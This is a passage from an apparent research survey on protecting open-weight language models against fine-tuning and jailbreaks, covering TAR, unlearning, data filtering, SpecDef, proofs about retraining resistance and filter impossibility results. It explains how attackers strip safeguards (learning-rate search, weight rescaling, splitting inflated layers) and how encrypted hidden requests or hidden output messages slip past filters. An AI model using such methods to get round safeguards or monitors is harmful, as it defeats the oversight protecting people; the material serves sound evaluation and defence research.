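Qi and colleagues then looked at why some runs failed. The first few training steps on a TAR model produced very large updates, which they suspect wrecked the model before it could learn anything. When they started the training more gently, the attack worked every time. TAR seems to have made the start of an attack unstable, an obstacle that a competent attacker can avoid. Training on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone also restored most of the forbidden knowledge, so by their check TAR had never removed it.

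An earlier release of the model didn't even need retraining to recover some of the capability. It scored about 25% on WMDP's biosecurity questions in the standard format, but more than 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. The later release fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

The summary of TAR's results also hid a weakness. The earlier version averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. Only two used low-rank fine-tuning, which largely broke the safeguard. Those two made up 7% of the average, even though an attacker would use one of them.

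*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found TAR substantially more resistant than a newer defence called SEAM, although one simple attack still succeeded against TAR 62% of the time on one set of harmful requests.

### How the defended models fared in TamperBench

TAR was also one of the five hardened models in TamperBench. Its worst-case score was 0.12 below that of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and after malicious attacks it refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. It was the only one of the five that still refused noticeably more often than the undefended model.

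But TAR was a much worse model even before any attack, scoring 18% on MMLU-Pro compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because TAR often left out the letter of its answer. A more lenient grader raised its score to 24%, still far below the other defended models. This is easy to miss because the utility bound limits only how much the attack reduces performance, not how much the defence has already reduced it.

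The results also depend on the harmfulness grader. Hossain and colleagues repeated the scoring with a smaller model trained to imitate the first grader. With this second grader, TAR averaged 0.41 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model, a much larger benefit than the worst-case scores suggest.

Another hardened model, CRL, lowered the harm caused by training on harmless text from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious training, its harm averaged 0.85, the same as with no defence.

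Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, below the 10% expected from guessing, yet malicious attacks still scored at least 0.70 on average. With four others, the average attack score on the two post-trained models stayed within 0.04 of its undefended level. Their version of TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

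Defences did better against a weaker attacker. The researchers limited an attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful, then tuned a defence called Booster to resist it. On Qwen3-8B, the tuning lowered the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no configuration scored below 0.82. Booster might therefore help against accidents, or against customers of a fine-tuning service that screens their data, but it would do little against someone who has the weights.

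### Relearning after unlearning

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how many training steps it takes for models that have been through unlearning or data filtering to score above 60% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. They did this to compare their own defence, SpecDef, with ten earlier ones. A run also stopped if the model's perplexity doubled, meaning that it had become much worse at predicting text, and this counted as a success for the defence.

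The table gives the average number of steps over three runs at four learning rates. "Not reached" means the model was still below 60% accuracy when training stopped at 510 steps. Its final accuracy is in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy at start | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached (56%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
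| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached (47%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | Not reached (46%) | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | Not reached (44%) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached (31%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered data | 40.8% | – | – | Not reached (48%) | 126 |

At ten times the lowest learning rate, TAR passed 60% accuracy in 66 steps. At the lowest rate, 510 steps raised its accuracy by two points, so a tester who tried only that rate would conclude that TAR is almost impossible to break.

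The learning rate also changes which method looks best. GradDiff seems nearly twice as strong as TAR at 5 × 10⁻⁶, but it is weaker than both TAR and NPO-SAM at 3 × 10⁻⁵. GradDiff's mean of 223 steps at the lower rate is also uncertain. The standard deviation is 248, which is what two runs of 80 steps and one that hit the 510-step limit would produce, so a single run could account for GradDiff's lead.

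Attackers can choose their own learning rate, so the smallest number in each row is the one that matters for security. It is 20 steps for ELM, 23 for RMU and 66 for TAR, compared with 10 for the model with no unlearning. TAR therefore increases the attacker's work between six and seven times, the most of any unlearning method in the table, but 66 steps is still very little work.

The bottom row is the strong-filter model from *Deep Ignorance*. It needed 126 steps at the highest learning rate and had gained only seven points after 510 steps at the next-highest. The two lowest rates are blank because even the unfiltered version of that model barely learns at them. These are the best results in the table, and they fit the idea that an attacker has to teach a filtered model things it never knew. The comparison is only rough, because the filtered model is not derived from Llama. Researchers also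 disagree about how broadly filtering helps. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that it works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for dispositions such as refusing.

The 60% target is also higher than the 48% at which the model with no unlearning starts, so an attack that reaches it has done more than restore what unlearning removed. Some of the training may make the model better at answering this kind of question. A target of 48% would measure restoration more directly, and every unlearned model would presumably reach it sooner.

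### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Casper and colleagues compared developers' claims about their own defences with outside testers' findings. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the most that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred training steps.

Part of this gap comes from counting in different units. One training step usually processes a batch of examples, so with 32 examples per batch, 10,000 examples take only 313 steps. But TAR's early claim was for 5,000 steps, and Qi and colleagues broke the model in 1,000 steps.

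Qi and colleagues suggest that security claims should be more like the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common tools. The rating is not a guarantee that nobody will ever open the safe, and the buyer knows exactly what the test allowed.

A hypothetical example shows what the equivalent rating for a model must include. A developer says a model "withstands 500 steps of fine-tuning", counting an attack as successful if the model reaches 60% on a test of the forbidden subject. Outside testers then do four fine-tuning runs, with 16 examples per step.

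| Run | Learning rate | Steps | Different examples | Score on forbidden test | General ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁶ | 500 | 8,000 | 31% | 1% |
| B | 10⁻⁵ | 70 | 1,120 | 62% | 4% |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 500 | 100, repeated | 45% | 6% |
| D | 10⁻⁴ | 20 | 320 | 64% | 35% |

Run A supports the developer's claim. Run B refutes it by restoring the capability in far fewer steps with a higher learning rate. Run C uses the same learning rate as Run B but fails because the attacker could find only 100 examples, so the claim might still hold for attackers who are short of data. Run D restores the capability fastest, in fewer than 20 steps, but it ruins the model for most other purposes, so it doesn't count if the claim includes a 10% utility bound.

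The developer could therefore report 500, 70 or 20 steps for the same model. A checkable claim would be: "In a search over learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, with up to 8,000 examples, no run reached 60% in fewer than 70 steps while losing at most 10% of general ability." The developer should also report the number of repeat runs, since different random seeds were enough to break TAR.

Even an accurate count of fine-tuning steps can make a defence sound stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that made such an attack ten times longer would add a few hundred dollars to its cost.

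## Whether resistance to retraining can be proved

Testing can show that a model is easy to retrain, but not that it is hard to retrain, because there may always be a faster attack that the testers didn't try. A developer who wants to promise that retraining will take at least a certain amount of work therefore needs a proof that covers untried attacks.

### Certificates for one attack and for many

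In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues set out what such a proof would have to establish. Their measure is the hitting time, the number of training updates before the loss on the attacker's data, averaged over any randomness in the attack, first falls to a chosen level ε:

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the released weights and θₜ for the weights after t updates. A is the attack protocol, which specifies which weights the attacker trains, how they draw examples, the step size and the optimiser (the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change in the weights). If the loss never falls to ε, the hitting time is infinite.

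A certificate is a proven lower bound B on the hitting time, which the developer calculates from some property γ(θ) of the released model:

B(γ(θ)) ≤ τ(θ; A) for every attack A in a stated family

Rosati and colleagues call a certificate "attack-relative" if the family contains only one attack. If the family contains more, the bound must hold for the fastest attack. A bound of one update is trivial, because a model that starts above ε always needs at least one.

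A model with two weights, a and b, shows how much the two kinds of certificate can differ. Its output is f = ab, the attacker wants an output of 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Each step of gradient descent adds η(1 − ab)b to a and η(1 − ab)a to b, where η is the step size. If the developer releases the model with both weights at zero, both changes are zero and the model never learns, so the certificate against gradient descent is infinite. But an attacker who sets a to 1 by hand before training will succeed, so the certificate gives no protection against any family of attacks that includes this move.

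No useful certificate can cover every attacker, since one could swap in a harmful model's weights without doing any training. The hitting time also excludes work done before training, so any claim about the attacker's total work must add it separately. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* describes attacks that remove safeguards without training, so a bound on training updates would not rule them out.

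Most published defences have no proven guarantee and have only been measured against attacks of a fixed length. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues surveyed fifteen of them in *A Few Steps Further* (2026) and found that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains for only a few steps. They then tested six on four models at three learning rates, and kept training for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples.

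In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. But one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B throughout, and in some runs harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, which might not count as a successful attack under a utility bound. Still, a defence that holds for one budget can fail at a slightly larger one.

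### Why removing information does not guarantee slow recovery

Filtering and unlearning seem to offer a basis for a proof. If the model no longer contains the dangerous information, an attacker should have to train that information back in, which should take time. Rosati and colleagues tested this reasoning using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent.

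One version, for filtering, measures how much the released weights depend on the harmful documents. That dependence is zero if the developer leaves all of those documents out of training and nothing else in the training depends on them. The other version, for unlearning, measures how much the model's internal representation of a question reveals about the right answer. If it reveals nothing, no method of reading that representation can do better than guessing from how common each answer is.

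A developer or an attacker can rewrite a model's weights without changing what the model computes, as with the rescaled networks that defeat exact extraction. If the rewriting is reversible, it also leaves both measures of information unchanged, because anyone could undo it, but it can greatly change how fast the model learns.

The two-weight model shows this. Multiplying a by 8 and dividing b by 8 never changes the product ab, so (1, 0) and (8, 0) are the same function. Both output 0. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent gives:

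| Released weights | Change in b | Output after one step | Steps to reach an output of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | About 150 |
| (8, 0) | 0.08 | 8 × 0.08 = 0.64 | 3 |

With a = 8, the first step changes b eight times as much, and each change in b has eight times the effect on the output, so the step changes the output 64 times as much.

Rosati and colleagues prove that a certificate that depends only on information must give the same bound to a model and any function-preserving rewriting of it, so the bound can't exceed the hitting time of the faster version. The bound could still be useful if every version were slow to retrain, so they also needed an example where the information is zero but recovery is fast.

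In one example, the input X is either −1 or +1, and the right answer is X itself. The model outputs aX, and the developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)². One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 takes a from 0 to 1, which makes the model always right. The same release could come from perfect filtering, if a was never trained and all the useful training went into other weights. Therefore, for any class of models that includes this one, a certificate based on these measures alone cannot guarantee that retraining takes more than one update when the measured information is zero.

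A model can also keep all the information but take longer to retrain. Suppose a one-weight model trains on a single harmful example, whose label is +1 or −1, and then on harmless examples with label 0. Each harmless example shrinks the weight towards zero without changing its sign, so the label can still be read perfectly from the weight. With a step size of 0.5 throughout, an attacker needs two updates to bring the loss down to 0.01 if the harmful example came last, but three if three harmless examples followed it. Rosati and colleagues saw a similar trend in Pythia-160M, a small language model, which generally relearned a task faster if the task had come later in training.

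These examples are simple, and the one-step recovery works only because the input already contains the answer. Teaching a language model virology would probably require changing more than one parameter. The mathematics rules out a general guarantee based on information alone, but it leaves open whether filtering slows attacks on real models.

An attacker can also easily overcome some of the slowness that rewriting creates. In the two-weight model, an attacker starting from (1, 0) can reach 0.64 in one step by raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.64. Rosati and colleagues confirmed this on a small trainable layer attached to Pythia-160M. They set the layer to output nothing, so that it held no information about the answers, and shrank the signal feeding into it by different amounts. At the same learning rate, the layer typically reached 70% accuracy after one update with the full signal, but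 took about 306 updates with the signal at a fiftieth of its strength. Multiplying the learning rate by 2,500 would cancel the difference exactly.

In another test, the researchers unlearned two news categories from BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, and then rescaled it. Recovery took 25 steps instead of 280, even though the attacker could choose the best of three learning rates for each version. But this was a single run, and both versions recovered fastest at the highest rate, so trying higher rates might have narrowed the gap.

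### The dispute over Deep Ignorance

Data filtering had the strongest experimental support of any defence against retraining. *Deep Ignorance* tested it on models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Its strong filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

The researchers then attacked the models with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, which took around 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as models with earlier defences, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back either. The defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and put a passage containing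 the answer in its prompt.

Rosati and colleagues argue that these results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". To test this, they rescaled the released models' attention layers. An attention layer computes two lists of numbers for each word, a query and a key, and multiplies queries by keys to determine how much each word draws on the others. Multiplying every query by α and dividing every key by α leaves those products unchanged. For example, a query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1) give 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. With α = 8, they become (8, 16) and (3/8, 1/8), which still give 5. The rescaling takes one pass through the weights that produce the queries and keys, and needs no data.

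The researchers retrained the strong-filter model and an unfiltered one on 1,173 questions from WMDP's biosecurity set and kept another 100 for testing. The accuracies below are averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

| Model | Scale α | Median updates to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% ± 1.8 | 60.0% ± 2.2 |
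| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% ± 7.6 | 42.7% ± 5.4 |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% ± 5.0 | 45.3% ± 4.1 |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% ± 4.4 | 54.0% ± 5.0 |

Rescaling the filtered model brought its training accuracy to 69.3%, close to the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction increased the updates it needed from 125 to 225, more than the filtered model needed, even though nothing had been removed from its training data.

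The held-out scores are less favourable to Rosati and colleagues' argument. Rescaling cut the filtered model's deficit from about 15 points to 6, and with only 100 test questions and three runs, the remaining gap could be real or noise. Training accuracy is a poor measure of recovered knowledge because a model can raise it by memorising the answers.

Even the held-out questions may partly measure something other than biology. *Deep Ignorance* reports that choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, about the same as the filtered model's original score of 45.3%. Its researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Rosati and colleagues drew on the full set, and a model trained on over a thousand such questions could learn these tricks.

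The attack was also far smaller than the one it was meant to explain. It used one optimiser, plain gradient descent on small batches, at one learning rate, for 293 updates of four questions each. The three runs differed only in the order of the questions. The researchers checked accuracy every 25 updates, so the original difference in speed between the filtered and unfiltered models (150 updates against 125) is only one interval between checks.

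The experiment also doesn't test an unfiltered model with α = 8, a comparison that Rosati and colleagues' theory requires. An attacker would choose the version of each model that learns fastest, but the researchers sped up only the filtered one. If the unfiltered model also learned faster with α = 8, filtering could keep its advantage.

The experiment therefore shows that a rewriting that takes little compute can change which model looks harder to retrain in a short attack. It does not show that the resistance over 10,000 steps was an illusion, and elsewhere in the paper Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to "these runs and budget". The *Deep Ignorance* researchers do not appear to have published a reply.

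*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) gives another reason to doubt that filtering alone is a strong barrier, although it did not test rescaling. Glarou and Jaggi trained models with up to about one billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to lower a protected model's loss on such text to that of an unfiltered model. The attacker could choose the best learning rate and schedule for each model.

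When the most medical 20% of the training data was filtered out, the attacker needed only 0.10 million tokens to succeed against the largest model. Glarou and Jaggi's own method adds regular training steps during pretraining that make the model worse at predicting medical text. With this method, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering, compared with three times as many for the smallest model. That is still only 0.01% of the text used in pretraining, and the attacker eventually succeeded against every method Glarou and Jaggi tried.

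These numbers are hard to compare with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Medicine is a much broader subject, the models were smaller, and a model's loss on medical papers can fall because it has learned their style as well as their facts. Still, both studies suggest that what happens during pretraining matters more than unlearning afterwards. Neither provides a certificate, because both measure only particular attacks.

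### SpecDef, a defence based on rewriting

If rewriting a model can speed up retraining, a developer might also use rewriting to slow retraining down. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues proposed such a defence, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), which works by making training unstable.

In the two-weight model, starting from (8, 0) made learning faster. Starting from (1000, 0) with the same step size of 0.01, the attacker's first step moves b to 10 and the output to 10,000, far past the target of 1. The next step overshoots by far more in the other direction. Training from this start is stable only with a step size below about two millionths.

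An attacker could easily use such a small step in this tiny model. In a language model, though, a learning rate low enough for the most sensitive direction may be too low for all the others. Many language models don't learn below a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶, because the updates become too small to have any numerical effect. SpecDef is designed to make training unstable at every rate above that.

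The developer applies it once, before release:

1. Choose some of the model's layers. Most of the experiments used five, chosen at random.
2. Split each layer's weight matrix by singular value decomposition and multiply its largest components, typically the top 25, by a large number α.
3. Insert an extra layer next to it that shrinks the same components by the same factor.

If a layer were a single number, 3, and α were 10,000, the developer would replace it with 30,000 followed by 0.0001. These still multiply to 3, so the model's answers stay the same apart from rounding. Even with α at one billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than about one percentage point.

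Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on the ELM version of Llama-3.1-8B, which attackers could retrain in 120 steps or fewer without SpecDef. With α = 10,000, every run at every learning rate they tried wrecked the model within about 10 steps, which again counted as a success for the defence. The model's biosecurity score stayed near or below chance. Optimisers designed to cope with uneven slopes did somewhat better, but the best of them, Muon, also failed once α reached 100,000.

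A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, just as moving from (1, 0) to (8, 0) did. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an attack at the lowest learning rate took 580 steps without SpecDef. With SpecDef at α = 1,000, it took an average of 16 steps, although at least one run became unstable.

The proof behind SpecDef doesn't certify that retraining will take an attacker more steps. Rosati and colleagues prove that inflating the singular values can make the loss surface as steeply curved as the developer likes. They then use standard formulas in which more curvature means more training steps. But these formulas give a number of steps that is enough for training to succeed, and an attacker may need fewer. The faster attack on gpt-oss-20b shows that greater curvature doesn't always slow training. The evidence for the slowdown at high α is therefore mainly experimental.

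SpecDef also blocks training of every kind. Someone adapting the model to legal documents faces the same instability as someone training it to help with a weapon, and adaptation is one of the main reasons to download a model.

### What an informed attacker has to pay

An attacker who knows about SpecDef can restore the original matrix by multiplying each inflated layer by the layer that compensates for it. The earlier lock with a secret matrix K fails in the same way. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and did not try to disguise the extra layers, because they had found a more general attack that would work even if the layers were disguised.

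The attacker splits each inflated layer into several layers that share the inflation between them. A factor of one million is the product of two factors of 1,000, or three factors of 100. If the largest singular value in any of the model's n layers is M, the attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k), by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers

Each added layer increases the model's size by a similar amount, so the total increase is linear in k. Rosati and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about the network and its data, rewriting the model can increase the curvature without limit only by inflating the weight matrices. They conclude that no defence that works by slowing convergence can be secure against an informed attacker.

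The table shows how many training steps the attacker needed to get the Llama model with one inflated layer above 60% on the biosecurity questions. "Unstable" means that training wrecked the model before it passed 60%.

| Layers the attacker added | α = 1 (no defence) | α = 10⁵ | α = 10⁶ | α = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |
| 1 | 80 | 130 | Unstable | Unstable |
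| 2 | 30 | 80 | 100 | Unstable |
| 3 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The developer made α 10,000 times larger, going from 10⁵ to 10⁹, and the attacker responded with two more layers.

Defending every layer of a model makes an attack take more memory and time. On SmolLM2-360M, a small model that refuses harmful requests, ordinary fine-tuning removed the refusals within 10 steps. After Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to all the layers, the attacker had to make the model about 4 times larger for α = 10⁵, 6 times for 10⁶ and 10 times for 10⁷. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A good home computer could still handle the attack on a model of this size.

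A longer cipher key adds far more to an attacker's work, for the same effort by the defender, than a larger α does. Each extra key bit doubles the work of an exhaustive search, so 126 more bits multiply it by about 10³⁸ and add almost no work for the user. Raising α also takes a developer almost no effort, but the attacker's work grows only with the logarithm of α. In the single-layer experiment, the attack worked when each layer carried a factor of about 300. At that rate, even an α of 10³⁸, which is close to the largest value a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold, would require only about 15 added layers for each inflated one.

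SpecDef can burden honest users more than the attacker. Its extra layers more than doubled the size of SmolLM2, from 360 to 876 million weights, which adds computation every time users run the model. The attacker also adds layers, but needs them only during training. Because these layers are linear, the attacker can multiply them together afterwards and return to a model of the original size. Honest users could shrink the model in the same way, but that would remove the defence.

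### Safety against accidents and security against adversaries

Rosati and colleagues still consider SpecDef useful because they distinguish two purposes for a defence. In what they call the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the defence. A company might fine-tune a downloaded model on customer emails and weaken its refusals without noticing, or a model might drift into unsafe behaviour because its training happens to reward it. In the security regime, somebody wants the forbidden capability and will adapt to whatever defence they find.

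An attack-relative certificate could be enough for safety. People who remove safeguards by accident tend to use common optimisers and ordinary learning rates, and have no reason to split layers or rescale queries and keys. A developer could list the usual settings, show that training under them fails before it does harm, and tell users how to switch the protection off when they need to adapt the model. SpecDef fits this purpose reasonably well, although it also blocks harmless training.

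Security requires a bound that holds for the fastest attack the attacker can carry out, and nobody appears to have proved a useful one for a language model. According to the October paper, such a proof would have to bound the attacker's progress at every point in training, rather than rely on a measurement of the model at release. This is difficult because training changes the features the model learns from, which changes how fast it learns later.

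Rosati and colleagues expect a large training bill alone to deter adversaries with little skill or money, but not a state that wants a weapon. They make the usual exception for attackers who can afford to train or distil a replacement. For stronger guarantees, they suggest looking beyond training speed to hardware that verifies what it is running, or to forms of encryption that let people use a model without reading its weights. Both would make a downloadable model less open, because they would restrict what someone holding it can do with it.

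## Getting forbidden behaviour from an unmodified model

An attacker who cannot retrain a model can still look for prompts that make it produce forbidden output. The severity of such a jailbreak depends on how many answers the attacker can get and whether they can choose the questions.

### One answer, a chosen answer or every answer

The grades of signature forgery fit jailbreaks well. In an existential jailbreak, the attacker gets at least one forbidden output, whatever it is about. In a selective jailbreak, the attacker gets an answer to a forbidden question fixed in advance. In a universal jailbreak, the attacker can reliably get answers to every question in a stated set.

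People who test models already use the word "universal", but in a slightly different sense. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on many different requests. A universal signature forger may do fresh work for each message. An attacker who needs a new prompt for every question, but can always find one, therefore corresponds to a universal forger but does not have a universal jailbreak in the briefing's sense.

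Suppose testers try four prompts on five forbidden questions, which makes 20 attempts on each of two models.

| Prompt | Questions model X answers | Questions model Y answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 2, 4 | None |
| C | 5 | None |
| D | None | None |

Both models answer in 5 of 20 attempts, or 25%, and both fail the existential test. If the testers chose question 3 in advance, only model Y fails the selective test. Model Y also has a universal jailbreak, prompt A, while no single prompt gets more than two answers from model X. But an attacker who can try all four prompts on each question gets four of the five answers from model X. Model X's developer could therefore report a success rate of 25%, 40% or 80% from the same tests.

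A claim about reliability must also state how many attempts the attacker may make, because models choose their words partly at random. If a prompt works once in 50 attempts on average, an attacker who sends it 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one success.

Anthropic ran a public test for universal jailbreaks in early 2025. VentureBeat reported that the test had eight levels focused on chemical weapons, and that participants had to beat them all with one jailbreak. Someone who beat seven would have failed the challenge but still obtained forbidden answers. Anthropic's researchers were especially concerned about universal jailbreaks because these could let non-experts carry out complex scientific processes, which probably require many answers. But under these grades, "no universal jailbreak" is the weakest promise a developer can make about a model, because it allows any number of separate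 failures.

### Whether anyone can say what counts as harm

All of these grades require a rule for deciding which outputs are forbidden. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that nobody has a satisfactory one. They compare stopping jailbreaks with the older problem of stopping an attacker from making an image classifier give the wrong label. A typical version lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. A program can check both the limit and the label, yet researchers have not solved even this problem after a decade of work.

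The limit on pixels exists because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. Jailbreaks have no equivalent limit, since instructions for a weapon are forbidden whatever the prompt was. But some prompts still shouldn't count, such as one that pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, because the attacker learns nothing. In the AIOracle game, φ would have to exclude this case, because the rule about trivial wins applies only to attackers who changed the training data.

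Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. An attack can fool the judge as well as the model, so a strong attack may look like a failure. If a developer used the same judge as an output filter, the defence would get a perfect score by definition. Using human judges only partly solves the problem, since someone without expertise can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

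The search for attacks is also unreliable. Automatic methods consistently find the worst inputs for image classifiers, but in 2025 people were still better than programs at finding jailbreaks, so a failed automatic search was weak evidence that a model was safe. Developers also change closed models without notice, so a later researcher may be unable to repeat a test.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier must still output "cat" for pictures of cats. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, including a series of harmless-looking answers.

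They still see value in jailbreak research, since showing that a deployed model will help with something plainly dangerous is useful even without a precise definition of harm. But for scientific progress, they recommend narrower problems with exact rules, such as attacks limited to a prefix of fixed length.

### A winning rule that nobody can run

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* does not discuss this criticism, but its approach partly answers it. The paper accepts that no program can compute φ and defines the security game anyway. Signature games differ in that the challenger can check a forgery with the public key.

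We can prove things about a rule φ even if φ can't be computed. Suppose φ forbids the system from revealing private data and from giving weapons instructions. The model enforces the first part, and a filter on its answers enforces the second. If attackers can defeat the model's part at most 3% of the time and the filter's part at most 2%, they can break the combined rule at most 5% of the time, provided a blocked answer counts as acceptable. The paper proves a general version of this result, which holds whatever the two parts of φ are.

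The proof doesn't supply the 3% and the 2%, though. Those have to come from tests, which need a judge. If a judge finds that 4% of attacks succeed, and it disagrees with φ on at most 3% of the outputs, the true rate is between 1% and 7%. Experts must first check a sample of outputs to establish the 3% limit on disagreement. The sample must come from real attacks, because a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may do much worse on answers from an attacker trying to fool it.

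The game therefore answers part of Rando and colleagues' objection. Anyone who uses it must state the attacker's access and the baseline, and can combine claims about separate components. It doesn't help them measure harm or agree on what harm is, so two developers with different versions of φ could run the same attack on the same model and correctly reach opposite verdicts.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

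Many developers put a filter in front of the model to block harmful prompts. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (July 2025) proved that for some models no such filter can work. They assume that the filter does much less computation than the model, because a filter of equal power could replace the model and would itself need aligning. The filter's designers can query the model but can't use its weights. The filter must also let through nearly all harmless prompts, which have to be varied.

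Finally, the proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. If r is 2, n is 77 and t is 10, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Using more processors doesn't help, because each squaring uses the result of the one before.

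The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know that 77 is 7 × 11. They can replace the exponent, 2¹⁰ or 1,024, with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. If n is large enough, nobody else is known to be able to find its prime factors and take the same shortcut.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a forbidden request using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A language model uses random bits to sample words, so the attacker generates a harmless prompt with an ordinary language model, using these bits in place of fresh ones. The prompt looks like any other from that model.

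Ball and colleagues pair this attacker with a model built to cooperate. The model recovers the bits from the words of the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't detect that the prompt contains a hidden request. In other versions of the proof, the attacker and the model use cryptographic keys, and even filters that do more computation than the model can't detect the request.

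The theorem proves that such a model exists, a much weaker claim than that every model has this flaw. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reported the broader conclusion that any safety system with less computing power than its model will always have vulnerabilities. Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behaviour is contrived, but reply that contrived flaws have become real threats before, as when a thief stole more than $60 million in 2016 through a weakness in Ethereum contracts that had seemed purely theoretical.

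Quanta Magazine describes an experiment from October 2025 in which disguised requests got past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok because the models could decode the requests and the filters could not. This is some practical evidence that the gap in computing power between the filters and the models matters for real products, although a better filter might have stopped those particular requests.

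NIST, the US standards agency, has announced a separate proof based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It shows that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every prompt from an attacker who adapts to it. NIST concludes that developers should keep monitoring and updating their guardrails.

### Changing the model and the meaning of harm

Ball and colleagues also proved a theorem about output filters, which check the model's answers. This time the filter may do more computation than the model. They start with any harmless model, M, and build another, M′, that hides messages in its answers the way the attacker's prompts do. They then define a new measure of harm that counts an answer as harmful if it contains one of these messages. No efficient filter can tell the answers of M′ from those of M, so none can block the harmful ones.

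*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that this lets the attacker replace both the model and φ. The filter fails because the new model and the new rule share a hidden channel that it can't read. In the AIOracle game, the attacker cannot rewrite φ. M′ would also break the completeness requirement, since it gives harmful answers even when nobody is attacking it.

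This is a good objection for a developer who has a particular model and a settled idea of harm. It is less convincing if the developer doesn't trust the model, which is the situation Ball and colleagues had in mind. Some real harms are also hard to see in the text of an answer, such as their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm exclude clients with certain characteristics.

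The objection applies only partly to the theorem about prompt filters. That proof also needs a specially built model, but it does not redefine harm.

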